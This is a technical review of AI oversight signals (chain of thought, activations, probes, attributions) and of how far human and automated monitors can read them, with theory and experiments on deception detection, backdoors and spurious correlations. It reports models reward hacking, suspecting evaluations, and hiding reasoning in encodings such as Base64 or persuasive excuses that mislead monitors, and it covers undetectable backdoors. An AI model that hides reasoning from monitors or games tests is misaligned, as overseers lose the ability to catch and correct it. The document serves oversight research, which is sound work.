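# When Oversight Signals Hold an Answer That Human Reviewers Cannot Read

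## Oversight signals, their readers and what it means for a property to be encoded

People who develop or deploy an AI model judge it largely from records of its work: the text it writes before answering, the numbers it computes while producing the answer, and the scores that other programs derive from those numbers. An oversight signal is any such record that an overseer inspects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. People who inspect a signal may miss a fact in it that matters for safety, and some developers now place an automated reader between the signal and those people.

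Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs a safety test that puts a model in a simulated workplace, where it learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to retire it and that he is having an affair. The test checks whether the model will blackmail him. In one run Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied a tool that describes a model's internal numbers in English, and one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the description is right, the model suspected a test, and its refusal is weak evidence of how it behaves outside one. A reviewer with only the written reasoning could not have detected that suspicion, and adding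 the internal numbers would not have helped, because a person cannot interpret long lists of them.

### Four kinds of signal

Those numbers are activations. An activation is the list of numbers a neural network computes at one layer for one token, which is a word or part of a word. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 entries and the model has 32 layers, so a transcript of a thousand tokens yields about 131 million numbers. The reviewer sees rows of numbers such as 0.13, −1.72, 0.04, with no labels on the columns.

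A probe reduces all this to one number. It is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict a property from activations, and it outputs a score, such as 0.93 for "deceptive". Anyone can read the score, but it doesn't show which part of the transcript produced it or whether the probe responds to deception itself.

Attributions are scores for how much each input, training example or internal part contributed to a model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491, along with a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the attribution graph for that answer, an internal feature labelled "ends in 91" outweighed another labelled "ends in 92". Such features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many parts, few of them active at once. People or other models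 then label the parts one by one. The reviewer sees a diagram of labelled boxes and weighted lines, and needs to do some work to conclude from it that the model relied on its own arithmetic rather than the tool's.

The chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, and it is the signal people find easiest to use. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) collects lines that models have written while misbehaving, such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

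A reader is anyone or anything that turns a signal into a judgement about the model: a person, a classifier, a language model, or an agent that can run its own tests. A second reader is an automated reader between the signal and the human reviewer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several used in sequence for the company's internal monitoring. Activation probes come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

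### Encoded properties and the reading gap

A property is encoded in a signal if some procedure can use the signal to predict the property in new cases better than the other available information allows. The comparison matters because, if a test is openly announced in the prompt, a procedure that recognises tests from the activations is no evidence that the activations add anything to the prompt. The definition doesn't require that a human could carry out the procedure, so a property can be encoded in activations that no human will ever be able to interpret by eye.

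The reading gap is the difference between the best performance a signal permits and the performance a given reader achieves with it. Nobody can measure the best performance directly, because someone may still find a better procedure, but the best procedure found so far gives a lower bound. Suppose a probe on a model's activations scores 0.95 at separating honest from deceptive transcripts, and a person given the same activations scores 0.50. The person's reading gap is then at least 0.45.

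The usual scale is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two bad transcripts score 0.9 and 0.4 and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bad transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one good transcript, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

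AUROC compares one bad case with one good case, so it does not depend on how common bad cases are, but the reviewer's workload does. Suppose a share b of all transcripts is bad (the base rate), and a reader raises the alarm on a share h of the bad ones and a share f of the good ones. The share of alarms that are real is then bh / (bh + (1 − b)f). If h is 95% and f is 1%, about 99 alarms in 100 are real when half the transcripts are bad, but fewer than one in 100 is real when one transcript in 10,000 is bad. Experiments usually set the base rate far higher than any developer would expect in ordinary use. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where it is easy to discard a suspicious action and have the model try again.

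### Three ways to show that a property is encoded

The most direct way to check a reader's report is to plant the property. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a hidden property, such as a false belief about baking cakes or a secret word that it must hint at but never say. Since the researchers know what they planted, they can mark a reader's report as right or wrong. In a lighter version, they leave the model unchanged, plant a fact in its prompt and test whether a reader can recover the fact from the activations.

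Planting a property in a model establishes the correct answer, but not whether a particular signal contains it. If every reader fails, the property may be missing from the signal or only hard to find there. A reader that does well on a model organism may owe part of its success to a trace much stronger than a naturally acquired property would leave. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of such models before and after finetuning, on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, and finds that the difference alone points to the training topic. It attributes this to overfitting on uniform training data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of the trace, though the model then sometimes absorbs the planted property less well.

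Researchers can test prediction on new cases without planting anything. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard procedure. For an input x, the model computes activations f_l(x) at layer l. Researchers take examples whose property z they already know, train a probe g to predict z from f_l(x), and score its predictions on examples it has not seen. The score means little unless it is compared with a baseline, such as a classifier that always gives the most common answer or a probe on a randomised version of the same model. The randomised model is a useful baseline because even random features retain a good deal of information about the input.

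A probe's high score may also reflect what the probe itself has learned rather than what the representation encodes. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), check for this by giving each word a fixed random label, which a probe can predict only by memorising words. They subtract the probe's score on this control task from its score on the real one and call the difference selectivity. A high score on the real task with low selectivity suggests that the probe has memorised the answers.

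Researchers have to fit the control to the shortcut a probe could use in their data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe predicts whether an internal state from a chain of thought will lead to the right answer once the experimenters transplant it. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. In one control, the experimenters shuffle the success labels among states at the same position, train a probe on the shuffled labels, and subtract its AUROC from the original probe's, leaving a difference that cannot come from position.

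Some shortcuts are harder to rule out. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be recognising individual words, since a given word usually belongs to one category. A probe for deception could similarly pick up the vocabulary of the stories in which its training examples happened to be set. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are not enough on their own. The problem is worse in the opening example, because a model's belief that it is in a test is unobservable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could at best make inputs look more or less like tests and check whether their measure changed accordingly.

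A probe finds only the property that someone chose beforehand. For open-ended searches, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) favors sparse autoencoders, but notes that probes and other supervised methods often do better when the concept is known.

The most important limit on prediction is that a probe can decode information that the model does not use. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers train a model on data where every example has the same value of some property. The property is then useless for the task, but a probe may still learn to predict it from the model's activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. How well a probe could detect a property did not indicate how much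 the model depended on it.

How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants. Someone who only wants to catch sabotage can use a trace of it that the model itself doesn't use, as long as the trace keeps appearing alongside the sabotage. But nothing in the model's computation links the two, so a change in the inputs or in training could end the correlation without warning. Anyone who wants to say that the model "knew" it was in a test, or refused for that reason, needs evidence that the model used the information.

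That evidence comes from changing the signal's content and observing the behaviour. With a chain of thought, researchers can alter a step and see whether the answer changes. To edit activations meaningfully, they can use the natural language autoencoder from the blackmail example, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from those words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it tends to complete with a line about a rabbit. They took the description of the activation at the end of the first line, changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. If the couplet now ends on a mouse, the edited content influenced the rhyme.

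The edit may instead have made the word "mouse" more likely everywhere, as the researchers themselves point out. In a second experiment, they asked for an odd number under a prompt that rewards even ones. They changed only "reward" to "penalty" in the description, words that name neither kind of number, and compared the effect with that of a random edit. A shift towards odd numbers is then much harder to explain in the same way. An edit that changes nothing is less informative, because the model may hold the same content at another layer or spread it over several tokens, so that changing one copy leaves behaviour the same.

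### Four failures that look alike

A reviewer who inspects a signal and reports nothing wrong may have failed in any of four ways, and the report would be the same in all four cases.

The answer may be absent from the signal. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) observe in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training shapes a chain of thought to produce a well-rewarded answer, and a monitor later uses the text for a different purpose. Distinctions that matter only to the monitor can disappear from the text, especially when developers train for short reasoning. A model may also do the incriminating part of its reasoning in its activations, so Korbak and colleagues warn against treating harmless-looking text as strong evidence of safety.

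An oversight signal can also contain the answer in a form that people cannot parse. Activations are the extreme case, but text can have the same problem. For example, "TGV0J3MgaGFjaw==" is "Let's hack" in Base64, a common computer encoding. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) separately grade each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. An encoded text can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. Legibility depends on the reader. They grade it for the person who wrote the prompt, so a chain of thought in another language scores 0 for legibility even if a program could easily translate it.

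A signal can also be readable but too long or noisy to search. A reviewer would understand an incriminating sentence in a transcript of several hundred pages, but may never find it. Neither of the two grades measures this problem directly, and Emmons and colleagues expect only an indirect penalty when a model buries the relevant lines in harmless text.

Finally, the reviewer may see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. For example, a programmer might read that the model wrote the expected test results straight into its code "to keep things simple" and accept that reason. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) distinguish this error from a failure to interpret the reasoning at all, and expect it to be the more common of the two when today's language models act as monitors.

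Each failure has its own test, and a second reader is not the remedy for all of them.

| Failure | What would identify it | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No procedure yet tried beats the other information at hand | Another signal, or training that puts more of the reasoning into the text |
| Unparseable | Reviewers succeed once they have a plain-language translation | A second reader that translates |
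| Buried | Reviewers succeed once they see only the relevant passage | A second reader that searches |
| Misjudged | Reviewers can point to the passage and still reach the wrong verdict | Better instructions, or a second reader that argues from the evidence |

Absence is the hardest of these to establish, because a stronger procedure might succeed where earlier ones failed. If the property is absent from the signal, a second reader of the same signal can't recover it, and a fluent machine reader may hide the absence by giving a plausible answer anyway. An experiment in which people miss something supports using a second reader only to the extent that its design identifies which failure occurred. The experiments with human and machine readers should be judged by this standard.

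## Theory: information that is present but not extracted

Theory can define exactly the best performance that a signal permits, whereas experiments can only put a lower bound on it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to do this for explanations of a model's predictions, such as highlighted words or a list of labelled internal features. They treat an explanation as a signal and value it by how much it can improve somebody's decisions.

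### The ideal reader

A decision task consists of the possible states of the world, a prior probability for each state, a set of actions, and a utility u(a, s) for taking action a in state s. An overseer's task might have two states (the model misbehaved or it did not) and two actions (flag the transcript or pass it). If the right action has utility 1 and the wrong one has utility 0, average utility equals accuracy.

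Guo and colleagues' ideal reader knows the joint probability p(v, s) of every signal v and state s. On seeing v, this reader updates the prior by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The average score that results is the benchmark:

R_V = E_v [ max_a E[ u(a, s) | v ] ]

Nobody who has only the signal v can beat the benchmark, R_V, on average. The baseline, R_∅ = max_a E[u(a, s)], is the best average score for someone who acts on the prior alone. The value of the signal is the difference, Δ = R_V − R_∅.

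A signal can have high value even when each of its parts has none on its own. In an artificial example, two attribution scores, A and B, are each high or low with equal probability, independently. The model misbehaves when exactly one of them is high.

| Score A | Score B | Model misbehaves | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | no | 1/4 |
| low | high | yes | 1/4 |
| high | low | yes | 1/4 |
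| high | high | no | 1/4 |

Half the cases are bad, so the baseline is 50%. If a reader looks only at A and finds it high, one of the two remaining rows is bad and the other is good, so the reader is still guessing. The same is true of B, so a reader who considers the scores separately is right 50% of the time. A reader who considers them together is right every time. The pair therefore has a benchmark of 100% and a value of 50 points, although each score alone has a value of zero.

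Adding up the scores is of limited help. A reviewer who flags every case with at least one high score is right in three of the four rows, but flags half the good cases. If the reviewer instead ranks cases by a weighted sum of A and B, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights, because each weight determines two comparisons between a bad and a good case, and the bad case ranks higher in one and lower in the other. If a display lists inputs one by one in order of importance, the reader still has to work out which ones to consider together.

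### Why an explanation adds nothing for the ideal reader

Let X be the inputs to a model, Ŷ its prediction, and Z an explanation that some method computes from the two. One might expect the ideal reader to do worse without the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 1, that this is never so:

R_{X, Ŷ, Z} = R_{X, Ŷ}

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce signal 2 from signal 1 without knowing anything more about the state, then signal 1 is worth at least as much as signal 2 in every decision task. Anyone who has the inputs and the prediction can compute the explanation, so the inputs and prediction alone are worth at least as much as all three together. Anyone who has all three can discard the explanation, so the reverse also holds, and the two values are equal. By the same reasoning, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal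 reader who has all the model's inputs.

An explanation can therefore help only readers who fall short of the ideal. The same is true of a second reader's report, because it is also a function of the signal. In the two-score example, the report "exactly one of the two is high" is useless to a reader who already considers the scores together, but it raises accuracy from 50% to 100% for a reader who considers them separately. Random variation in how a language model words its report doesn't change this, as long as the variation is unrelated to the state.

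The proposition assumes that the reviewer has the same signal as the second reader, which is often false. A reviewer who has only the transcript may learn something new from a report on the activations. An ideal reader with the transcript and the model's weights could recompute those activations, but few reviewers have the weights and none could do the computation by hand. An investigator agent that asks the model new questions also produces records that were not in the original signal.

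A report can also lose information. If the reviewer sees the report instead of the inputs, the ceiling drops from R_X to R_Z. Guo and colleagues divide the total value into what the explanation conveys by itself (R_Z − R_∅) and what the reader could still get only from the inputs (R_X − R_Z). The report "score A is high" conveys nothing by itself and leaves all 50 points in the inputs, so no later reader who has only that report can recover them.

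### Three values of an explanation

The theoretic value is R_X − R_∅, the most that anyone could gain from the inputs. It depends on the task and is the same for every explanation method, so researchers can compute it before they build or test one. Guo and colleagues illustrate it with a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and no biopsy scores 0.5. On chest image data, the theoretic value is about 0.12, a quarter of the baseline, so there is room for an explanation to help.

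The choice of utility matters a great deal when misbehaviour is rare. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, a reviewer who passes everything is right 99.99% of the time, so no signal can improve accuracy by more than 0.01 percentage points. An overseer would have to weight a missed sabotage far more heavily than a false alarm. Where people disagree about the weights, Guo and colleagues take the signal's lowest value over a family of scoring rules, one for each level of suspicion at which a decision-maker might switch between two actions.

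The human-complementary value is the part that people do not already capture. To estimate it, researchers record people's decisions without the explanation and give the ideal reader those decisions instead of the inputs. In the example, the ideal reader reaches 75% using the verdicts of the reviewer who flags any high score, which leaves 25 points to gain. This method credits people with information even when they use it badly. A reviewer who was wrong every time would leave nothing to gain, because the ideal reader would reverse each verdict.

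The behavioural value is the change in people's average score when they receive the explanation, and measuring it requires an experiment. It can be negative. For example, a reviewer who pairs the scores correctly but then defers to a second reader that is right 90% of the time drops from 100% to 90% accuracy. The behavioural value can also exceed the theoretic value if people scored below the baseline without the explanation. Guo and colleagues regard that as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling people the base rate would also have helped them.

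How a report helps depends on the reader's limitation. Some readers take in only a degraded version of the inputs, and a report helps them if its relation to the truth is easier to work out than that of the raw data. Translating activations into English is meant to help in this way. Other readers form the right beliefs but act on them erratically, and a report can help them judge when to rely on a model's verdict. Guo and colleagues also consider an agent who has no idea how inputs, predictions and truth are related. Such an agent benefits only from a report that directly conveys how likely each state is. A reviewer seeing descriptions of activations for the first time is close to this position, because they have no experience of how often the descriptions are right.

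### How much a chain of thought can add

In their information-theoretic analysis of chain-of-thought monitoring, Anwar and colleagues work with similar ideal readers. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the model's final output, and Y the property to detect, such as whether the model's code cheats on its tests. One ideal monitor sees only the prompt, and another sees the prompt and the chain of thought. The difference between their accuracies is the uplift, δ, and it satisfies

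0 ≤ δ ≤ √( 2 · I(Y; Z | X) )

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who has already read the prompt. It must be in nats, the natural-logarithm unit (one bit is about 0.69 nats). With 0.02 nats, the bound is √0.04 = 0.2, so the chain of thought can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. With zero nats, the answer is absent from the signal, and no monitor can gain accuracy by reading it.

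The proof has three steps. First, for a given prompt and chain of thought, the ideal monitor's accuracy equals the probability of the most likely answer, so the uplift is the average rise in the largest probability. Second, this rise is at most the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. Third, Pinsker's inequality bounds that sum by the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average of this divergence is the mutual information.

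The bound is at least twice as large as it needs to be. Probabilities add up to one, so a rise in one means an equal total fall in the others, and no single probability can change by more than half the sum of the absolute changes. This tightens the bound to √(I/2), or 10 points at 0.02 nats. In the two-score example, suppose the prompt gives score A and the chain of thought gives score B. The chain of thought then carries 0.69 nats of information about misbehaviour, and the true uplift is 50 points. The tighter bound allows 59 points, while the original allows 118, which is more than the maximum possible uplift of 100.

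Neither version is very useful when misbehaviour is rare. If one output in 10,000 is bad and the prompt gives no hint which, a chain of thought that reveals every bad one carries about 0.001 nats of information. The original bound then allows accuracy to rise by up to 4.5 points, although it can actually rise by only 0.01 points. The bound can show that a chain of thought is nearly useless to every monitor, but not that any actual monitor will benefit from one that is rich in information.

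### Information about the output is not enough

Part of the case for monitoring written reasoning is that on hard tasks a model may need to reason in text to reach its answer. The text must then carry information about the output, so that I(O; Z | X) is above zero. Anwar and colleagues ask whether this is enough for a monitor. If Y depends only on the output and the prompt, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

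and neither quantity on the right can be negative. When the chain of thought carries no information about the output, it carries none about Y either, and the uplift is zero. Information about the output is therefore necessary. It is not sufficient, because all of it may concern features of the output that have no bearing on Y.

Suppose a chain of thought specifies a program's algorithm and layout, but reads the same whether or not the program will contain a shortcut for the known tests. A reader can predict most of the program from it but learns nothing about the shortcut. A justification that the model makes up to fit its answer, or an extract copied from the answer, would also carry information about the output. Anwar and colleagues propose to train models for more of this information. Support for that proposal has to come from their experiments, because the equation alone does not guarantee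 that any of the added information concerns Y.

The equation also assumes that Y depends on the output. This holds for whether code cheats, which is a property of the code, but whether a model believes it is in a test is a property of the model, and Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis applies to such cases. In the blackmail test, a model that suspects a test and a model that doesn't can produce the same refusal. If only the suspicious model wrote its suspicion down, the chain of thought would reveal the suspicion without carrying any information about the output, so even the claim of necessity would fail. The uplift bound would still hold, because its proof doesn't use this assumption about Y.

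### Two sources of error in a real monitor

Actual monitors fall short of the ideal one, and Anwar and colleagues trace the shortfall to two tasks that a monitor has to perform. It must work out from the prompt and the chain of thought what the model will do, and it must judge whether that counts as misbehaviour. Write π(O | X, Z) for the true distribution of the model's outputs and q(O | X, Z) for the monitor's prediction of it. Write g(Y | X, O) for the correct judgement of an output and v(Y | X, O) for the monitor's judgement. The monitor's accuracy is then at most √(2ε) below the ideal, where

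ε ≤ E[ KL( π(O | X, Z) ‖ q(O | X, Z) ) ] + E[ KL( g(Y | X, O) ‖ v(Y | X, O) ) ]

The divergence between π and q is the information gap, and the divergence between g and v is the elicitation error. If the information gap is 0.02 nats and the elicitation error is 0.06, ε is at most 0.08. The shortfall is then at most √0.16, or 40 points. Removing the information gap lowers that limit only to about 35 points.

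Reasoning in cipher widens the information gap. A persuasive excuse in the text, or an instruction planted to mislead the monitor, increases the elicitation error. Training the monitor on samples from the monitored model can narrow the information gap, while a more capable monitor or more computation per case can reduce the elicitation error. The formula has no separate term for an incriminating sentence buried in a long trace, because a monitor that misses it could get either the prediction or the judgement wrong.

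If the monitor predicts outputs with the model's own distribution, then q = π and the information gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to write its reasoning in cipher is its own best monitor. The elicitation error remains, because the model must still recognise and report misbehaviour.

The condition q = π is also stricter than it may look. It holds if overseers give the model the original prompt and chain of thought and let it continue, for instance by sampling several final outputs and checking each. If they instead give a copy of the model the transcript under a new prompt and ask whether the writer cheated, the condition may fail, because the theorem does not guarantee that the copy will interpret the text as the original did.

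### Information beyond the reach of efficient readers

The ideal reader has unlimited computing time, which no person or program has. Suppose an overseer knows that some pair of numbers in an activation follows the two-score pattern, but not which pair. An activation with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million pairs. Unlike a person, a program can test them all if it has enough labelled examples. If the pattern involves three numbers, there are about 11 billion combinations, and the count keeps growing steeply as more numbers are involved.

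Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what a reader can compute. Their motivating case is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Claude Shannon's classical theory the messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them. An ordinary reader gets nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the reader to a family V of prediction methods and define

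I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any method in V can reach when predicting Y from X. Log loss penalizes a method for giving low probability to what turns out to be true. H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss without X. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to Shannon's mutual information.

Processing a signal can never increase its information in Shannon's sense, but it can increase its usable information. If V consists of ordinary methods for processing language, the encrypted messages have about zero usable information and their decrypted versions have more. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing creates no new information and only makes the existing information more usable. A second reader that translates a signal for a person is meant to do the same.

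The two-score example has the same structure. Let V be the family of linear probes that output a probability. The best such probe gives every case a 50% chance of misbehaviour, so the usable information in the two scores is zero. Once a second reader adds "exactly one is high" as a third input, the same family can extract the full 0.69 nats. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states more generally that a highly nonlinear encoding of a property can have high total information but low usable information.

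When Y is a property of the output, an ideal monitor that sees the prompt and the output does not need the chain of thought. But Anwar and colleagues point out that a limited monitor may do better with the chain of thought than with the output, because the text can spell out a step that the code only implies.

Usable information depends on the task as well as the reader. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) replaces log loss with any utility function and compares two families of readers, one that can decode a message and one that can't. Its measure is the difference between what the two families gain from the message. If the message raises the decoders' score from 60% to 90% and the others' from 50% to 60%, the difference is 20 points. Because the measure compares gains, a reader that starts from a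 low score can gain more than another reader and still perform worse. An overseer choosing between readers would also need their actual scores.

A newer measure, epiplexity, is less useful for this purpose. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines it as the structural information that an observer with limited computation can extract from data, whether or not that structure is relevant to a particular task. Two signals with the same epiplexity could therefore differ completely in what they reveal about misbehaviour.

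Some information is beyond the reach of any efficient reader, human or machine. The clearest results concern backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let anyone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering its input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two such results. One is that, if secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can put a backdoor into any model, and no one limited to querying the original and backdoored models can efficiently find an input on which they differ.

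Their other result is that no efficient algorithm can tell a model with a backdoor from a clean one, even with the trained model's complete description and its training data. This assumes that certain mathematical problems, about lattices or hidden structure in random data, are hard to solve. The result covers only two training methods, random Fourier features and a similar one for networks with a single hidden layer. The trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

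Full access to a model's internals therefore does not guarantee that any practical reader can find what is in them, and a second reader would fail along with the human reviewer. The proof does not extend to large language models trained by the usual methods. It also assumes that someone planted the backdoor on purpose, whereas many of the properties that overseers look for would arise unintentionally in training.

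Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, limits the threat further. Many attackers install a backdoor by poisoning the training data, so only the labels of the examples convey the rule for what counts as a trigger. The attacker's training procedure therefore learns the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with access to the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to recover it. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For a learnable rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, and for a hard one both stayed at chance.

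The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which Kaneko's theorem does not supply. Overseers looking for deception have the same problem. If a model acquired a habit from ordinary training data, then an efficient procedure was able to learn it, and by analogy with Kaneko's argument, a reader with similar data could probably learn to recognise it. But this is only an analogy, and the overseer may not know which data to use.

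Questions about a simple, transparent model can still be hard to answer. People often call decision trees interpretable because anyone can follow a path through one. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) constructs a question about these trees, based on whether changing any single feature would alter a classification, and proves it NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer it in a reasonable time for every large tree, though many particular trees may still be easy.

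### The size of the gap for real reviewers

None of these results gives the size of the reading gap for a person with a particular signal. Proposition 1 holds equally whether a reviewer is one point or fifty points short of the ideal. The bounds on chain-of-thought monitoring are upper limits, sometimes far above what is attainable. To measure the gap, researchers need an estimate of the benchmark and data on how readers perform.

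The benchmark is difficult to estimate when signals are long, because hardly any signal occurs twice. If each signal appears only once, an "ideal reader" fitted to the data gets every answer right by memorising it. To address this, Guo and colleagues group similar signals into clusters and check the result on held-out cases. The benchmark then applies to the clustered signal, and a person who reads the original may see details that the clustering removed.

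Xu and colleagues prove that researchers can estimate usable information for machine readers from a sample, with an error bound that shrinks with sample size and grows with the complexity of the family V. The guarantee doesn't extend to people, because nobody can write down the family of methods available to a human reviewer.

Guo and colleagues tested their framework on a small audit. They trained one model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then asked Qwen3-14B, a language model standing in for a human reader, to tell which model had written a piece of generated text. Qwen3-14B also received the most important sparse autoencoder features, with labels. The top three features carried nearly all the available value, leaving only about 4% in the inputs. Yet accuracy rose by only 2 points with three features and by 4 points with five, and Guo and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-14B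 left much of the information unused.

The comparison puts Qwen3-14B at a slight disadvantage. The ideal reader knows how often each feature occurs with each of the two models, while the prompt for Qwen3-14B asked for a yes-or-no verdict and gave no worked examples. Some of the shortfall may come from lack of experience, which practice could fix, and some from a failure to interpret the features. The shortfall could be larger or smaller for human reviewers. To measure how much a report helps them, researchers have to give it to some reviewers, withhold it from others and compare their verdicts.

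## Experiments with human readers of attributions and written reasoning

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran an early experiment of this kind on image classifiers. They built models with known defects and tested whether people could identify the defects from attribution maps. An attribution map is a picture the size of the input that shows the pixels that contributed most to the model's output as the brightest.

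### A background that the model had learned

One of the defects was a spurious correlation, a regularity in the training data that has nothing to do with the task. The researchers pasted every bird in a dataset onto a picture of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. When they tested the network on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, it classified 97% of them as the animal that had been paired with that background, so it had learned to rely on the background.

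To test whether the maps reflected this, they compared each map with two ideal maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares images patch by patch. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The strict ideal puts all the importance on the background and none on the animal. The relaxed ideal also takes into account which parts of the background the same method highlights when there is no animal. Across 15 attribution methods, average similarity to the relaxed ideal ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. Similarity to the strict ideal was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the methods and below 0.1 for the other two. A random map scored almost exactly 0.

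Participants judged a different model, a larger network that sorts dogs into ten breeds. In its defective version, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and blue sky for chihuahuas. The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model, they saw dogs of four breeds, the predicted breeds and the attribution maps. They rated whether the model was ready for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") and gave a reason.

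The maps came from three methods. The gradient method scores each pixel by how much the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one.

| Map | Mean rating, normal model | Mean rating, model relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
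| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants rejected the other defective models more firmly. For example, they gave a model trained on random labels median ratings of 1 or 2, mostly based on its wrong predictions. The background model was tested on images with the backgrounds it had learned, so its predictions would have been much less useful for spotting the defect. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on predictions and failed to identify defective models from the maps.

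With every type of map, a majority of participants said the background model's map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. With Integrated Gradients, at least half of participants rated the model 3 or higher, so some people must have read the map and still misjudged the model by not rejecting it.

The table supports a milder conclusion for the other two methods. Ratings fell by 1.5 and 1.8 points, so those participants could tell the two models apart, even if they did not reject the bad one outright. It is unclear how much the maps helped, because no group judged the models without them, and anyone could see from the images alone that all the beagles were standing in canyons.

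The similarity scores do not establish that the maps encode reliance on the background. Maps encode this reliance only if a sound model's maps look different, and the study did not score a sound model's maps against the same ideals. The study also measured similarity on the bird-and-dog network, not on the dog-breed model that people judged.

Some defects left little or no trace in the maps. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the map for an image under its wrong label with the map for the same image under its right one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the wrong label barely changed the map. Several methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced nearly the same map after the researchers had reset the upper layers of a network to random values, so a reader could not have learned from those maps that the layers were broken.

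Another test compared maps of clothing images from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on ordinary photographs. With one method, the maps had a visual similarity of 0.87, but their pixel rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03). A program can easily measure this difference, but a person comparing the two pictures would probably miss it.

### Cues that the user does not know about

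In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made the missing comparison with a sound model. They also considered a harder and more realistic case, in which the user doesn't know what shortcut to look for. Their example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray.

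The researchers trained models to rely on a visual cue, either a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The models estimated age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. To confirm the reliance, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. A model counted as relying on the cue if this switched more than 85% of its predictions to the cue's class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

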